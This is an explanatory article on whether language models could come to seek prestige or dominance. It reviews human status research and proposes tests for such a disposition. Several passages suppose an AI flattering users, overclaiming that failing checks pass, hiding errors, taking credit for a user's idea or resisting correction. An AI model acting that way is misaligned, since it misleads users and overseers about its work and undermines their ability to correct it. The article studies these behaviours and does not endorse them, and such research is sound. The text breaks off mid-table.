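# Whether language models trained on human text come to seek prestige or dominance

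## Dominance, prestige and how a language model is trained

Status seeking is behaviour that aims to raise or protect a person's standing in a group, which psychologists call social rank or status. People with high status have more influence, and others defer more readily to their judgement or wishes. People gain status mainly through dominance, which means frightening others into deferring, or prestige, which means having skills, knowledge or help to offer that others value. Many people want status for its own sake as well as for what it brings.

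Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a large body of text written by people who seek prestige and dominance. Developers then train them further, partly on human judgements of which answers are better. Either stage could in principle leave a model with something like these human motives. A model that sought prestige might flatter users, overstate its own work or hide mistakes, while one that sought dominance might bully people or resist correction. Researchers can check fairly easily whether models do these things, but it is much harder to tell whether they do them to gain status.

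### Two routes to rank

The present form of the distinction comes from the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*. Humans learn much of what they know by copying one another, and they do better if they choose carefully whom to copy. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) restate the argument as a sequence in *The Big Man Mechanism*. Once our ancestors could pick up detailed skills by watching, natural selection favoured those who ranked the people around them and watched the best. The best then had more would-be pupils than they could easily put up with, so pupils competed for access and, in return, helped with the experts' projects, gave way to them in conversation, praised them in public and brought them gifts. Finally, newcomers who could not judge a skill such as hunting could start by learning from whoever everyone else was watching and deferring to.

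Prestige spreads beyond the skill that earned it, because learners rarely know which of an expert's habits matter. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who watches the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She cannot tell which of these habits help him hunt, so she copies most of them. The same broad copying leads people to listen to a successful person on subjects that person knows little about.

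In this theory, the person of lower rank does the flattering. Henrich and Gil-White write that learners evolved dispositions "to sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with the people they copy. A chatbot that flatters its user, which AI researchers call sycophancy, therefore looks more like the learner than the person being copied.

Dominance is older than prestige, and humans share it with many other animals. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, explain its logic with the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology. Two animals meet over a resource of value V. Two Doves split it, and a Hawk takes it all from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and in the usual version the loser suffers harm C, so each Hawk can expect (V − C)/2, which is worse than getting nothing if C is larger than V. In that case, both animals gain from any visible difference that settles in advance who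 yields, such as size, a past victory or even who arrived first. Across many pairs, this produces a pecking order. Animals near the top hold their place through their ability to inflict harm or withhold benefits, and others defer to them for as long as the threat is believable.

The two kinds of rank differ in how people behave and carry themselves. Melting Asphalt's *Social Status*, an essay on the theory, says that people avoid the dominant and seek out the prestigious. Dominant people take their perks and treat deference as a right, while admirers freely give perks to prestigious people, who often make a show of humility when others defer to them. According to Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, observers read a raised head, an open posture and a slight smile as prestige, and a lowered head with a neutral face and an open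 posture as dominance. A text chatbot has no posture, so any evidence about it has to come from its words and actions.

Suppose a senior engineer wants to delay a product launch to replace an ageing database, and a junior colleague objects. The engineer could cut the colleague off, remind them who will write their performance review in March, and call for a decision. The team would agree to the delay, but afterwards they would keep their opinions and take their next problem to somebody else. The engineer could instead go through two earlier outages, show how the old database could cause a third, and concede that the colleague is right about the expense. The team would agree to the delay here too, including a couple of people who have no view on databases but know this engineer has been right before. Some of the team would have changed their minds and would come back to the engineer for advice.

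Real engineers mix dominance and prestige. Zeng and colleagues point out that institutions often reward skill with power over money and jobs, so one person can end up both admired and feared. The engineer may also have no interest in rank and just not want the database to fail. So winning an argument, even through prestige, is not evidence of wanting prestige. This matters a good deal for language models, which routinely give confident expert answers.

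Not everyone accepts that people defer to the prestigious in order to learn from them. The Melting Asphalt essay objects that people admire Meryl Streep without wanting to learn acting, that they admire beauty, which nobody can copy, and that teachers would rank above research professors if prestige were about learning. It favors the view that prestige is a kind of credit for being useful to the group. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) reviewed the field evidence in *Prestige-biased social learning* and found it hard to say whether prestigious people really are more skilled. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation was correlated with archery aim, strength with a bow and knowledge of animal calls, but not with eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants, but its measure of prestige may have reflected formal office instead.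 These doubts are about why people defer to the prestigious, and they don't undermine the distinction between deference that people offer and deference that someone extracts.

### What happens in small groups

In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues tested whether dominance wins influence among modern adults. Researchers disagreed at the time. Some held that groups give influence only to competent and generous people, while others held that influence comes mostly from intimidation. Cheng and colleagues put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and every member received a $5 bonus if that ranking scored well.

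Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance, with items such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with items such as "I respect and admire him/her". Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched the videos and gave their own ratings of influence. The researchers also measured influence without relying on anyone's impressions. For each student, they added up the gaps between the student's private rank for each of the 15 items and the group's final rank. They took a smaller total to mean more influence.

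The table gives the correlation of each outcome with peer-rated dominance and with peer-rated prestige, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
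| Likability, as group members rated it | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Likability, as outside observers rated it | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were both associated with influence, in the same groups and at the same time. They were uncorrelated with each other (r = 0.01), so students who were feared were no more or less likely to be admired. Likability clearly distinguished the two. In a second experiment, 59 other students watched six 20-second clips of the groups while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They looked at a person for about 1.6 seconds longer in total for each extra point of perceived dominance, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person talked and where they sat.

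The third row of the table is the weak one. Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the variation in how influential students seemed to their peers, but only 12% of the variation in the behavioural measure. The 84% must be partly due to the same people filling in both sets of ratings. The behavioural measure is also flawed, because a student whose private ranking happened to be near the group's average would score as influential without persuading anyone. The study was correlational, and its subjects were Canadian students who had just met. It supports the claim that fear and admiration are separate and that both accompany influence, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect on real decisions. It also does not measure what the students wanted, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately recorded the fear and respect that students had succeeded in producing, not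 their attempts to produce them.

Later work still distinguishes prestige from dominance but complicates the other findings. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) repeated the design with 30 established groups in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and chess clubs, replacing the moon task with a general knowledge quiz. Prestige and dominance were again linked with influence. But when members voted for someone to answer bonus questions with £500 at stake, neither prestige nor dominance predicted whom they chose. Although they hadn't seen the quiz scores, they chose the people who had scored highest.

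Dominance also seems to have more drawbacks outside the laboratory. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) had 496 people in four rural Colombian communities play games in which they could anonymously give money to named neighbours, take it from them, or pay to punish them by reducing what they had. Prestigious people received more money and were targeted less often for taking and punishment. Dominant people also received more money and had more friends, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them, and singled them out for taking and punishment. Some researchers still argue that coercion plays little or no part in human status, while Tracy and Witkower (September 2026) maintain that both dominance and prestige lead to status, though they acknowledge the published disagreement.

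*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) shows how prestige can build up without anyone seeking it. The researchers put 800 online participants in groups of ten and had them judge whether a display held more blue or yellow dots. After ten rounds alone, participants chose someone to copy in each of the next 40 rounds. They could see how often the others had copied each member, and how accurate each member had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds. In the researchers' model, the pull of a person whom others have copied P times grows as (1 + P) to the power s. They estimated s at 2.76, so doubling 1 + P makes the pull nearly seven times as strong.

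People relied on these copying counts most when they had the least information about accuracy. They gave the counts 3.35 times the weight of accuracy when they had seen one round of accuracy, and 0.40 times when they had seen ten. Yet in the one-round condition, the counts hardly tracked skill. A person who cannot check a chatbot's answer is in a similar position, and may defer to the chatbot because everyone else seems to. A language model can therefore have a lot of prestige whether or not anything in it seeks prestige.

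### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a vast collection of mostly human writing and adjust the parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

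−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it in light of everything before. Nothing in the formula favours polite writers over rude ones or true sentences over false ones. If the collection contains boasting, the model gets better at predicting boasts.

Prediction of this kind requires a lot of social knowledge. Cheng and colleagues open their paper with Henry Ford II, who ran his company partly by fear and would tell anyone who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." To give that line a high probability in a memoir, a model must have picked up something about who is speaking, who has just challenged him, and how such a man responds. It needs similar knowledge to predict a profile of Warren Buffett, their example of prestige, whom other business leaders travel to Nebraska to consult. Pretraining should therefore produce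 a model that can reproduce both styles well. Whether the model also acquires any of the motive depends on how models simulate characters.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into the Assistant, the character that replies to users. Developers first train it on examples of good replies. Then people, or other models that follow written guidelines, compare pairs of replies, and developers often train a second model to predict which reply these judges will prefer. That prediction serves as a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to make high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the number instead.

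In training, a reward is a signal used to adjust the model's parameters, not something the model collects as an employee collects a bonus. A model that was highly rewarded for pleasing people may have come to seek their approval, or it may just have acquired habits that happened to please them. Knowing the training procedure is not enough to tell which of these occurred.

Approval also differs from status. A rating applies to one reply, whereas prestige belongs to a person and carries over into the next argument, as it did for the engineer whom colleagues believed because of past successes. So training a model on ratings does not automatically train it to seek rank. But some behaviours would serve both approval and status. A hurried judge may prefer a reply that sounds expert or plays down an error, and a person anxious about their reputation would also try to sound expert and play down errors.

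### When would a model count as status seeking?

The statement that a language model "seeks dominance" can mean several things, and the evidence that each one needs is different.

The claim that a language model seeks prestige or dominance can mean that it can write status-seeking characters. A capable model will, if asked, write a scene in which a senior engineer humiliates a junior one. This ability is expected after pretraining on human text, and it is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies.

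Saying that a model seeks prestige or dominance can mean that it acts this way when a prompt gives it a role. A model told that it is the lead engineer in charge of four junior software agents may begin to issue orders and brush aside objections. This behavior could affect real work, so anyone who assigns such roles has reason to care about it, whatever the cause. But the prompt supplied the rank, and the model may only be acting as a lead engineer would in that sort of story.

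It can also mean that the model has a disposition, a stable tendency to act for the sake of its standing across situations, without being told to. For example, a user asks for an ordinary code review and nobody mentions rank, but the model still belittles another reviewer's comments or inflates its own contribution. This is the strong claim and most needs testing. The four tests below are working criteria for this reference, not an established instrument. Dominance and prestige need separate tests because, in people at least, one is a poor predictor of the other.

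A model might finish a programming job with one of ten checks still failing and tell the user that everything works. This is overclaiming, and it could be an attempt to look competent.

The behaviour should appear when the model has been assigned no role beyond the default Assistant, which is itself a character. The prompt should not imply one either. If the instructions mention a rival system, a league table or a promotion, they suggest a story about competition, and a model that is good at continuing stories will tend to continue it.

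A disposition should also recur across tasks. If a model overclaims only in programming, the cause might be a faulty automatic check that rewarded false reports of success. The case for a disposition is stronger if the same model also overstates how many documents it read for a summary, or takes credit for the user's idea. The behavior need not be perfectly consistent, because Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as strategies that people use in some situations and not in others.

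The best way to isolate status as a motive is to keep the task fixed and vary what is at stake for the model's standing. The code, the failing check and the request for a report stay the same. In one condition the user will use the report to decide how far to trust the model in future, and in the other the report goes into an archive and won't affect anyone's opinion of the model. If the model overclaims more in the first condition, its standing may be the reason, but any mention of consequences might also make it more likely to report success. The comparison therefore needs a third condition with a different stake, such as money the user could lose. This test conflicts with the ban on suggestive prompts, because the researcher has to convey the stakes. The best compromise is to find the behaviour in plain requests first, then vary the stakes by stating facts about the situation without hinting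 at how to behave.

Lastly, the behaviour should persist when the model loses something by it. Suppose the instructions make clear that an honest report of the failing check will bring more time and a better chance of finishing the job, while a false report will end the session. A model that overclaims only to complete its task now has reason to stop, while one that protects its image might carry on. The size of the loss matters. People who care about status also give it up when they would lose enough by keeping it, so a model that backs down when the loss is large could still have the disposition in a weaker form. Persistence is also ambiguous, because a fixed verbal habit, like opening every reply with praise for the question, does not respond to consequences and will continue however large the loss. A result from this test is therefore weak evidence until the same behaviour has been shown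 to rise and fall with the model's standing.

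## What drives status seeking in humans

The studies of small groups recorded who gained influence, but they provide little evidence of what those people wanted. Whether a language model could acquire the human motive for status depends on what that motive consists of.

People who seek status know who outranks whom and which remarks impress or embarrass. They have habits, such as mentioning a success early and passing over a mistake. They also care about their standing, so praise is pleasant and a snub can hurt for days. Human writing records the knowledge and the habits in great detail. It also describes the feelings, but a model can predict those descriptions well without containing anything that functions like the feelings, just as a person can read about hunger without becoming hungry. People may instead want status only because it brings them money, help and influence. In that case,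 there is no special feeling to pass on, and a system with goals and some understanding of people could work out the value of status for itself.

### Is the desire for status a basic motive?

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which amounts to prestige, and they exclude studies of dominance. They argue that a motive is fundamental only if it meets four conditions. Satisfying or frustrating it must affect long-term well-being and health. It must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. People must pursue it for its own sake, not only to satisfy another basic motive. And it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

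The review found that people whose standing in their friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations happier. When business students left for jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their standing. Among more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than any other need the researchers measured. In a study that exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus, those with lower standing in their community were more likely to develop an infection. Most of this evidence is correlational, and cheerful, healthy people may find it easier to win respect.

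Language models have no health, so the evidence on behaviour is more useful for thinking about them. People track status closely. Observers shown photographs of two colleagues with the background removed could judge well who ranked higher at work (r = 0.73). People also adjust what they say about themselves. One experiment tried to make some participants want status by having them imagine starting a job with good chances of promotion. They then rated themselves more highly than a control group did on skills that would impress in business, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic skills. In other studies, people gave more to a shared fund when others could see their contributions, and business students who cared more about their classmates' respect asked fewer of them for help.

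People react strongly to threats to their status. A meta-analysis of 208 studies found that tasks in which others might judge a person badly, such as doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience, raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without that element. Having high status doesn't seem to satisfy the desire for it. Participants who were told before a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry cared more about their opponent's respect than a control group did. *Striving for superiority*, a laboratory study of 226 people, found that participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. The desire to be the only one with high status puts people in competition, because only one person in a group can satisfy it.

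The condition that status must be an end in itself is the hardest to test. Anderson and colleagues concentrate on one rival explanation, that people seek status in order to belong. Status still predicted happiness, self-esteem and depression after researchers adjusted for how well liked or accepted people were. People also pursue the two goals differently. Participants who were told to get a partner to like them agreed more, smiled more and gave more compliments, while those trying to look competent avoided complimenting their partner. This suggests that people flatter more to be liked than to gain status, so a chatbot's flattery of its users is weak evidence of a desire for prestige, and boasting would be better evidence.

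Besides belonging, high status brings influence, privileges and access to scarce resources, and any of these could make people happier whether or not they value status itself. The review does not adjust for them as systematically as it does for belonging.

The review finds no consistent difference between men and women, and signs of the status motive in every culture studied, though cross-cultural research is scant. How people seek status varies with what those around them value. When asked how they won their supervisor's respect, people in the United States more often described showing competence, while people in Latin America more often described showing warmth. Status seeking therefore has no fixed form, which makes it difficult to detect from any single behaviour.

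### Separate desires for dominance and prestige

Anderson and colleagues left dominance out partly because few scholars, if any, had proposed that people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. Some people do say they enjoy it. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) introduced separate questionnaire scales for the desires for dominance, prestige and leadership. The dominance scale includes "I enjoy bending others to my will." The prestige scale measures how much people want respect and admiration, and whether they feel sad if nobody recognises their talents. The leadership scale measures the wish to take responsibility for a group and direct it towards a shared goal, which need not involve fear or admiration.

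Four hundred people in Britain and the United States completed the scales online, along with other questionnaires about their personality and behaviour. The table gives some of the correlations. Those between about −0.15 and 0.15 were not statistically significant.

| Self-reported measure | Dominance motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
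| Anger | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Fear of losing reputation | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Desire for close relationships | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Seeing oneself as special and admirable | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Helping others | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Leading positions in the past five years | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

People who wanted dominance were angrier and more verbally aggressive, while those who wanted prestige worried about their reputation. Someone who likes to take charge may have little interest in either dominance or prestige. Similarly, a software agent that starts to coordinate other agents could be doing so to finish the job rather than to gain status.

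The three desires still overlap, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.48. In the Canadian student groups, by contrast, other people's ratings of dominance and prestige were unrelated. So people who want admiration are somewhat more likely to want to push others around, even though people who are admired are no more likely to be feared. Suessenbach and colleagues found that three separate factors described the answers much better than one or two. Adding a general factor, which they interpret as a common hope for power, improved the fit a little. This factor accounted for 47% of the variance that the answers had in common.

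All of these measures rely on what people say about themselves, and the results were weaker when behaviour was measured instead. In another of their studies, 250 people received £3 and decided how much to give to a stranger. Those with a stronger dominance motive gave slightly less (r = −0.13), and the link was a little stronger after they had received nothing in two earlier rounds (r = −0.17). The prestige motive had almost no relation to giving in either case. Giving little is also a rather indirect measure of the wish to dominate someone.

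One motive may also lead to behaviour associated with the other. *Playing the Social Game* (2017), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh that used an early version of the scales, asked people to judge different goals and different ways of reaching them. People with a stronger dominance motive were more willing to endorse dominant methods, as expected. Unexpectedly, people with a stronger prestige motive gave higher ratings when the goal itself was a dominant one. The dissertation's interpretation, that the prestige motive serves long-term control over others, goes well beyond this small piece of evidence.

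Prestige and dominance are linked to different kinds of pride. Psychologists distinguish authentic pride, the feeling of having achieved something, from hubristic pride, which is closer to arrogance. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010), in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*, tested how each relates to prestige and dominance. Their first study used self-reports from 191 people. Their second added peer ratings for 91 members of existing groups, which is a useful check because arrogant people may overrate their own power. In both studies, authentic pride was associated with prestige and hubristic pride with dominance.

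Mercadante, Witkower and Tracy describe a loop in which pride helps people gain rank, and gaining rank makes them prouder, which motivates them to seek more. Correlations alone can't establish that order. But if the loop is real, pride is part of what keeps people seeking status, and a system that copied only their outward behaviour would lack that pride.

### Byrnes's theory of approval reward

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about the brain, proposed an explanation for why another person's good opinion feels good. In his account, the brain has something like the reward function of a machine-learning system. Built-in circuitry marks some events as good, such as eating when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain, and people learn to do what brings the good ones. Byrnes argues that some of this circuitry responds to other people's feelings, and he calls the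 part that responds to their feelings about us "approval reward". It is positive when someone seems pleased while thinking about us or dealing with us, and negative when they seem displeased.

Approval is more rewarding from some people than from others. In Byrnes's account, the brain keeps a running estimate of whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy's approval brings no reward. The reward also grows with physiological arousal, which tracks how important the encounter feels. This is why he writes of the approval of "friends and idols". A 13-year-old will adopt the tastes of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, whose approval brings little reward.

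Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises before it produces the reward, so a person who is alone can get a weaker version of the same pleasure by imagining an admirer's reaction. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he now suspects that he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He thinks the urge needs some explanation of this kind because rereading your own work is a poor use of time. He guesses that many people turn their attention to how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and he identifies the resulting pleasure with pride.

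Approval reward would explain several familiar behaviours. An employee who helps a manager's project succeed will enjoy the manager's gratitude, and may learn to look for more ways to help. But the employee would also enjoy that gratitude if a colleague had done the work and the manager didn't know. Approval reward therefore encourages people to claim credit for others' work, and to avoid blame for failures by feigning ignorance or sugar-coating the news. It also encourages sycophancy, because telling people what they want to hear pleases them immediately. Byrnes uses this to explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers. They choose companions whose approval feels good, and those companions feel an unusually strong pull to please someone so important.

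People sometimes react warmly to us because they like or admire us, rather than because of something we did. If their warmth is rewarding, being admired becomes rewarding too, and we start to seek prestige. Following a group's norms brings approval in a similar way, whether those norms concern honesty or clothing.

Byrnes attributes the desire for dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared", which he thinks has nothing to do with the approval circuit. If he is right, a system could have something like approval reward without any desire for dominance. The overlap in the questionnaires of Suessenbach and colleagues counts slightly against such a clean separation, though it could arise because people who care about power in general score higher on every scale.

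Very little of this is established neuroscience. Researchers know that the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, contains groups of neurons that govern basic drives. One group is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Byrnes models his friend-or-enemy setting on this arrangement. He acknowledges that nobody has found the neurons that would carry it out, and suspects they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that no one has studied. The approval circuit, its effect on imagined audiences and its role in all these social behaviours are conjecture. Byrnes concedes that evolution could just as well have built two, three or seven circuits where he proposes one.

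A reader raised the good objection that approval might explain why people follow a norm, but not why anyone would begin to punish others for breaking it. Punishing a liar wins approval only if observers already take punishment as a sign of honesty. In Byrnes's answer, people first get angry at those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone then learns to read anger at an act as a sign of caring about it, so displaying anger can win approval. This is plausible, but it means approval reward can't produce norm enforcement on its own.

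### Do people want status because it is useful?

People could also learn to seek status without having a special brain circuit for it. High-status people receive attention, privileges and a larger say in decisions, and Anderson and colleagues point out that these rewards could create a widespread desire for status even if evolution played no part. For example, a child might start seeking popularity after noticing that popular children get picked first.

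This differs from the evolutionary argument, in which the benefits of status went to our ancestors. Suessenbach and colleagues suggest that natural selection produced motives that now push people towards dominance or prestige even where neither brings any advantage. People could want respect without considering what they will gain from it, just as they can want sugar without calculating its calories.

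Byrnes's best reply is that people still care about approval when it can't do them any good. He argues that people are somewhat reluctant to do what a friend would condemn, even when they are certain the friend will never find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling anxious despite knowing that the spider can't escape. Sociopaths, in his view, feel little or no approval reward. He says they readily play for pity because it works and doesn't feel unpleasant to them, whereas most people dislike looking pathetic even when it would get them what they want.

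A defender of the usefulness view could answer that these are habits. Someone who has gained from approval every day since childhood might well come to value it for itself, and would go on wanting it even when it brings nothing. In the applause experiments that Anderson and colleagues mention, participants in five countries gave up money to receive applause, though the amount varied by country. Applause from strangers in a laboratory has almost no practical benefit, so the result counts strongly against the idea that people seek status only after working out what they will get from it. But these experiments also leave open whether people are born with the taste for applause or acquire it.

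That last question matters less for language models than for psychology. If people can learn to love status because of its rewards, then learning alone can turn a means into an end, without an inborn circuit. Human evidence can't settle whether training does this to a model.

A milder disagreement concerns what people want when they seek approval. Some hold that the goal is always prestige, so that when you bring Zoe good news, you look forward to her thinking better of you afterwards. Byrnes thinks that her pleasure at the news is already the reward, and that any gain in standing is incidental. He considers the dispute minor because both views predict nearly the same behaviour. That is probably true of people, who will usually meet Zoe again, but less obviously true of a chatbot that keeps no memory of her, since wanting to please her now could then lead to different behaviour from wanting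 to build a reputation with her.

### Does dominance earn status at all?

Researchers also disagree about whether dominance is an effective way to gain status. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that many findings had refuted the claim that dominance brings influence. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) compared three kinds of theory. Competence-based theories hold that people grant status to those who are able and willing to benefit them. Conflict-based theories hold that status goes to those who are able and willing to inflict harm. Dual-pathway theories, such as the one behind the distinction between prestige and dominance, allow for both. Durkee and colleagues concluded that status depends mainly on benefits, and that the capacity for harm adds little once benefits are taken into account.

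Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021) replied in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, partly by examining how the predictors in that analysis relate to one another. Ratings of the power to help and the power to harm may rise together, since a strong fighter is both a valuable ally and a dangerous enemy. If they do, a statistical model can't easily separate their effects on status, and may attribute nearly all of the effect to one of them.

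Much of the disagreement is also about what "status" means. Anderson and colleagues define it as voluntary deference, so coercion can't produce it by definition. If status means influence and access to resources, whether coercion can produce it is an open question. Zeng and colleagues use this broader meaning in their review and find that dominance still affects social influence and other outcomes. A bully can have influence over people who sincerely tell researchers that bullying lowers a person's status.

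Even in the broader sense, dominance is a risky way to gain status. Cheng (2020) argues that humans have evolved to tolerate hierarchies based on prestige and to resist coercion, often by banding together against the person at the top. In three studies with 1,246 participants, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues found that followers of dominant leaders united to resist and even remove them. In the field data from rural Colombia, dominant people attracted both gifts and punishment, which suggests that dominance can bring benefits as well as resistance.

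The costs of dominance may take time to appear. *The Leader Ship was destined to sink*, a study of narcissistic leaders, found that both dominance and prestige could help narcissists become leaders, but groups later thought less of them, probably because they were dominant and lacked prestige. A 20-minute experiment would be too short to show such a decline.

Wanting dominance does not reliably lead to getting it. In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova (2023) found that people with a low opinion of others' motives scored higher on the desire for dominance but not on the desires for prestige or leadership. Yet among about 9,000 employees whom she followed for up to ten years, the more cynical were less likely to reach a leadership position. Perhaps their behaviour alienated colleagues. Alternatively, Anderson and colleagues suggest that some people may turn to intimidation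 because they have already failed to win respect.

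## How a model could learn status seeking from text

People may learn to love status because it brings rewards. A language model might instead learn to seek status by imitating human writing, and *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models could reproduce human status hierarchies this way. For imitation to produce a disposition to seek status, human writing must contain status seeking in a form that a model can learn. The model must then come to associate this trait with the Assistant, which is only one of the many characters it can write.

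### Status in human writing

Many characters in novels compete for rank, but novels portray some of them more favorably than others. For *Graphing Jane Austen* (2012), 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature rated the motives and personalities of characters from nineteenth-century British novels, and sorted them into protagonists, antagonists and the associates of each. Antagonists showed dominance that threatened the community, while protagonists and their associates cooperated. *Hierarchy in the Library* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2008) also found that readers responded to the cooperative protagonists with positive emotions. The same readers judged both role and motive, so a reader who disliked a character may have been quicker to call that character domineering. Still, a model that learns to predict such novels will learn that the characters who show dominance are usually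 villains.

People also write to gain standing. A programmer answers strangers' questions on a forum that displays a reputation score beside each name. A scientist explains in a paper why earlier work fell short, and a job seeker lists two promotions on a profile and omits the project that failed. A model that learns to predict this kind of writing is learning to make bids for status, even if nobody in the text mentions status.

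In *The language of power*, Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a person's rank shows in such writing. They asked 200 people in Germany to describe themselves in up to five sentences. Another 200 described themselves in their professional role, including how others judged their work, much as people do in an online profile. The writers rated their own sense of power, dominance and prestige, and five strangers rated each writer from the text alone. The table gives the correlation between the writers' ratings and the strangers' average ratings.

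| Rating | General self-description | Professional self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of power | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Dominance | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Prestige | 0.39 | 0.35 |

A few sentences reveal something about rank, although dominance was much harder to detect when people wrote about their jobs. The researchers also used software to count words in more than 90 categories. People who felt powerful used fewer tentative words, such as "maybe", in both studies, and those who claimed prestige wrote in a more positive tone. No category of words was correlated with dominance in both studies.

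The strangers' accuracy in judging prestige depended heavily on tone. After Körner and colleagues adjusted for how positively the writers presented themselves, the correlation for prestige fell to 0.17 in both studies. A chatbot's confident, cheerful manner is therefore poor evidence that it seeks prestige, because it may have learned only the tone.

Pronoun use also varies with rank. In five studies of small groups and pairs, Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014), in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies*, found that people of higher rank paid more attention to others, and people of lower rank to themselves. The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* explains that high-status people used "I", "my" and "me" less, and "you", "we" and "us" more. A student might write, "I was wondering if I could ask you about my essay," and the professor might reply, "Can you send the draft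 before we meet?" The pattern appeared in both speech and writing, whether the differences in status already existed or the researchers created them.

Körner and colleagues did not find this link with pronouns. They suggest that the type of text may be responsible, since the earlier studies used emails, letters and chats. People asked to describe themselves can hardly avoid writing "I". The same problem would affect a test of chatbots. An assistant helping with somebody's tax return will write "you" far more often than "I", and so look high in status because of the task.

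### What text leaves out

Text is also a biased sample of how people seek status. Körner and colleagues note that people rarely proclaim their power and that dominance is socially undesirable. Someone who wants a promotion to outrank a rival will probably write in the application that they want to contribute more. A model trained on that application would be exposed to the bid for status but not the reason for it.

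People often intimidate others without leaving a written record. Most research on how people signal rank has examined voices and bodies, including interruptions, pitch and loudness. A manager who threatens a colleague by mentioning an upcoming performance review during an argument is unlikely to put the threat in the minutes. If anyone writes it down, it will probably be the colleague, in a complaint, or a novelist drawing on a similar experience.

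These gaps affect prestige and dominance differently. Training text contains a great deal of writing by people who are seeking prestige, though they usually don't state their motive. Its depictions of dominance come more from victims and from fiction, where the dominance tends to be extreme and the writer tends to disapprove. A model may therefore learn more about how a tyrant talks than about how an ordinary manager gets their way. The size of this bias is uncertain because the studies of novels and self-descriptions did not measure the contents of a training collection.

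### The persona selection model

Being able to write both the manager and the colleague does not make a model like either of them. *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offers an explanation of how a model's Assistant character gets human traits. In this account, a model predicts text by simulating the people and characters in it, called personas. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing what kind of thing it is. Anthropic argues that we can discuss the Assistant's goals and personality as we discuss Hamlet's, without assuming that the computer system running it has a human-like psychology of its own.

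The account can be put in terms of probability. Pretraining gives a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each post-training example is evidence about which version is the right one. Personas that would have been likely to give the example's answer gain probability, and the rest lose it. This is Bayes' rule:

P(persona | answer) = P(persona) × P(answer | persona) / P(answer).

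Suppose that in a training example, a user and the Assistant fix a bug together, and the user finds the cause. The user asks for a summary to send to the team, and the Assistant takes all the credit in it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the Assistant can only be a modest helper, a boastful expert or a bully. The numbers below are invented.

| Persona | Probability before | Chance of grabbing credit | Product | Probability after |
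|---|---|---|---|---|
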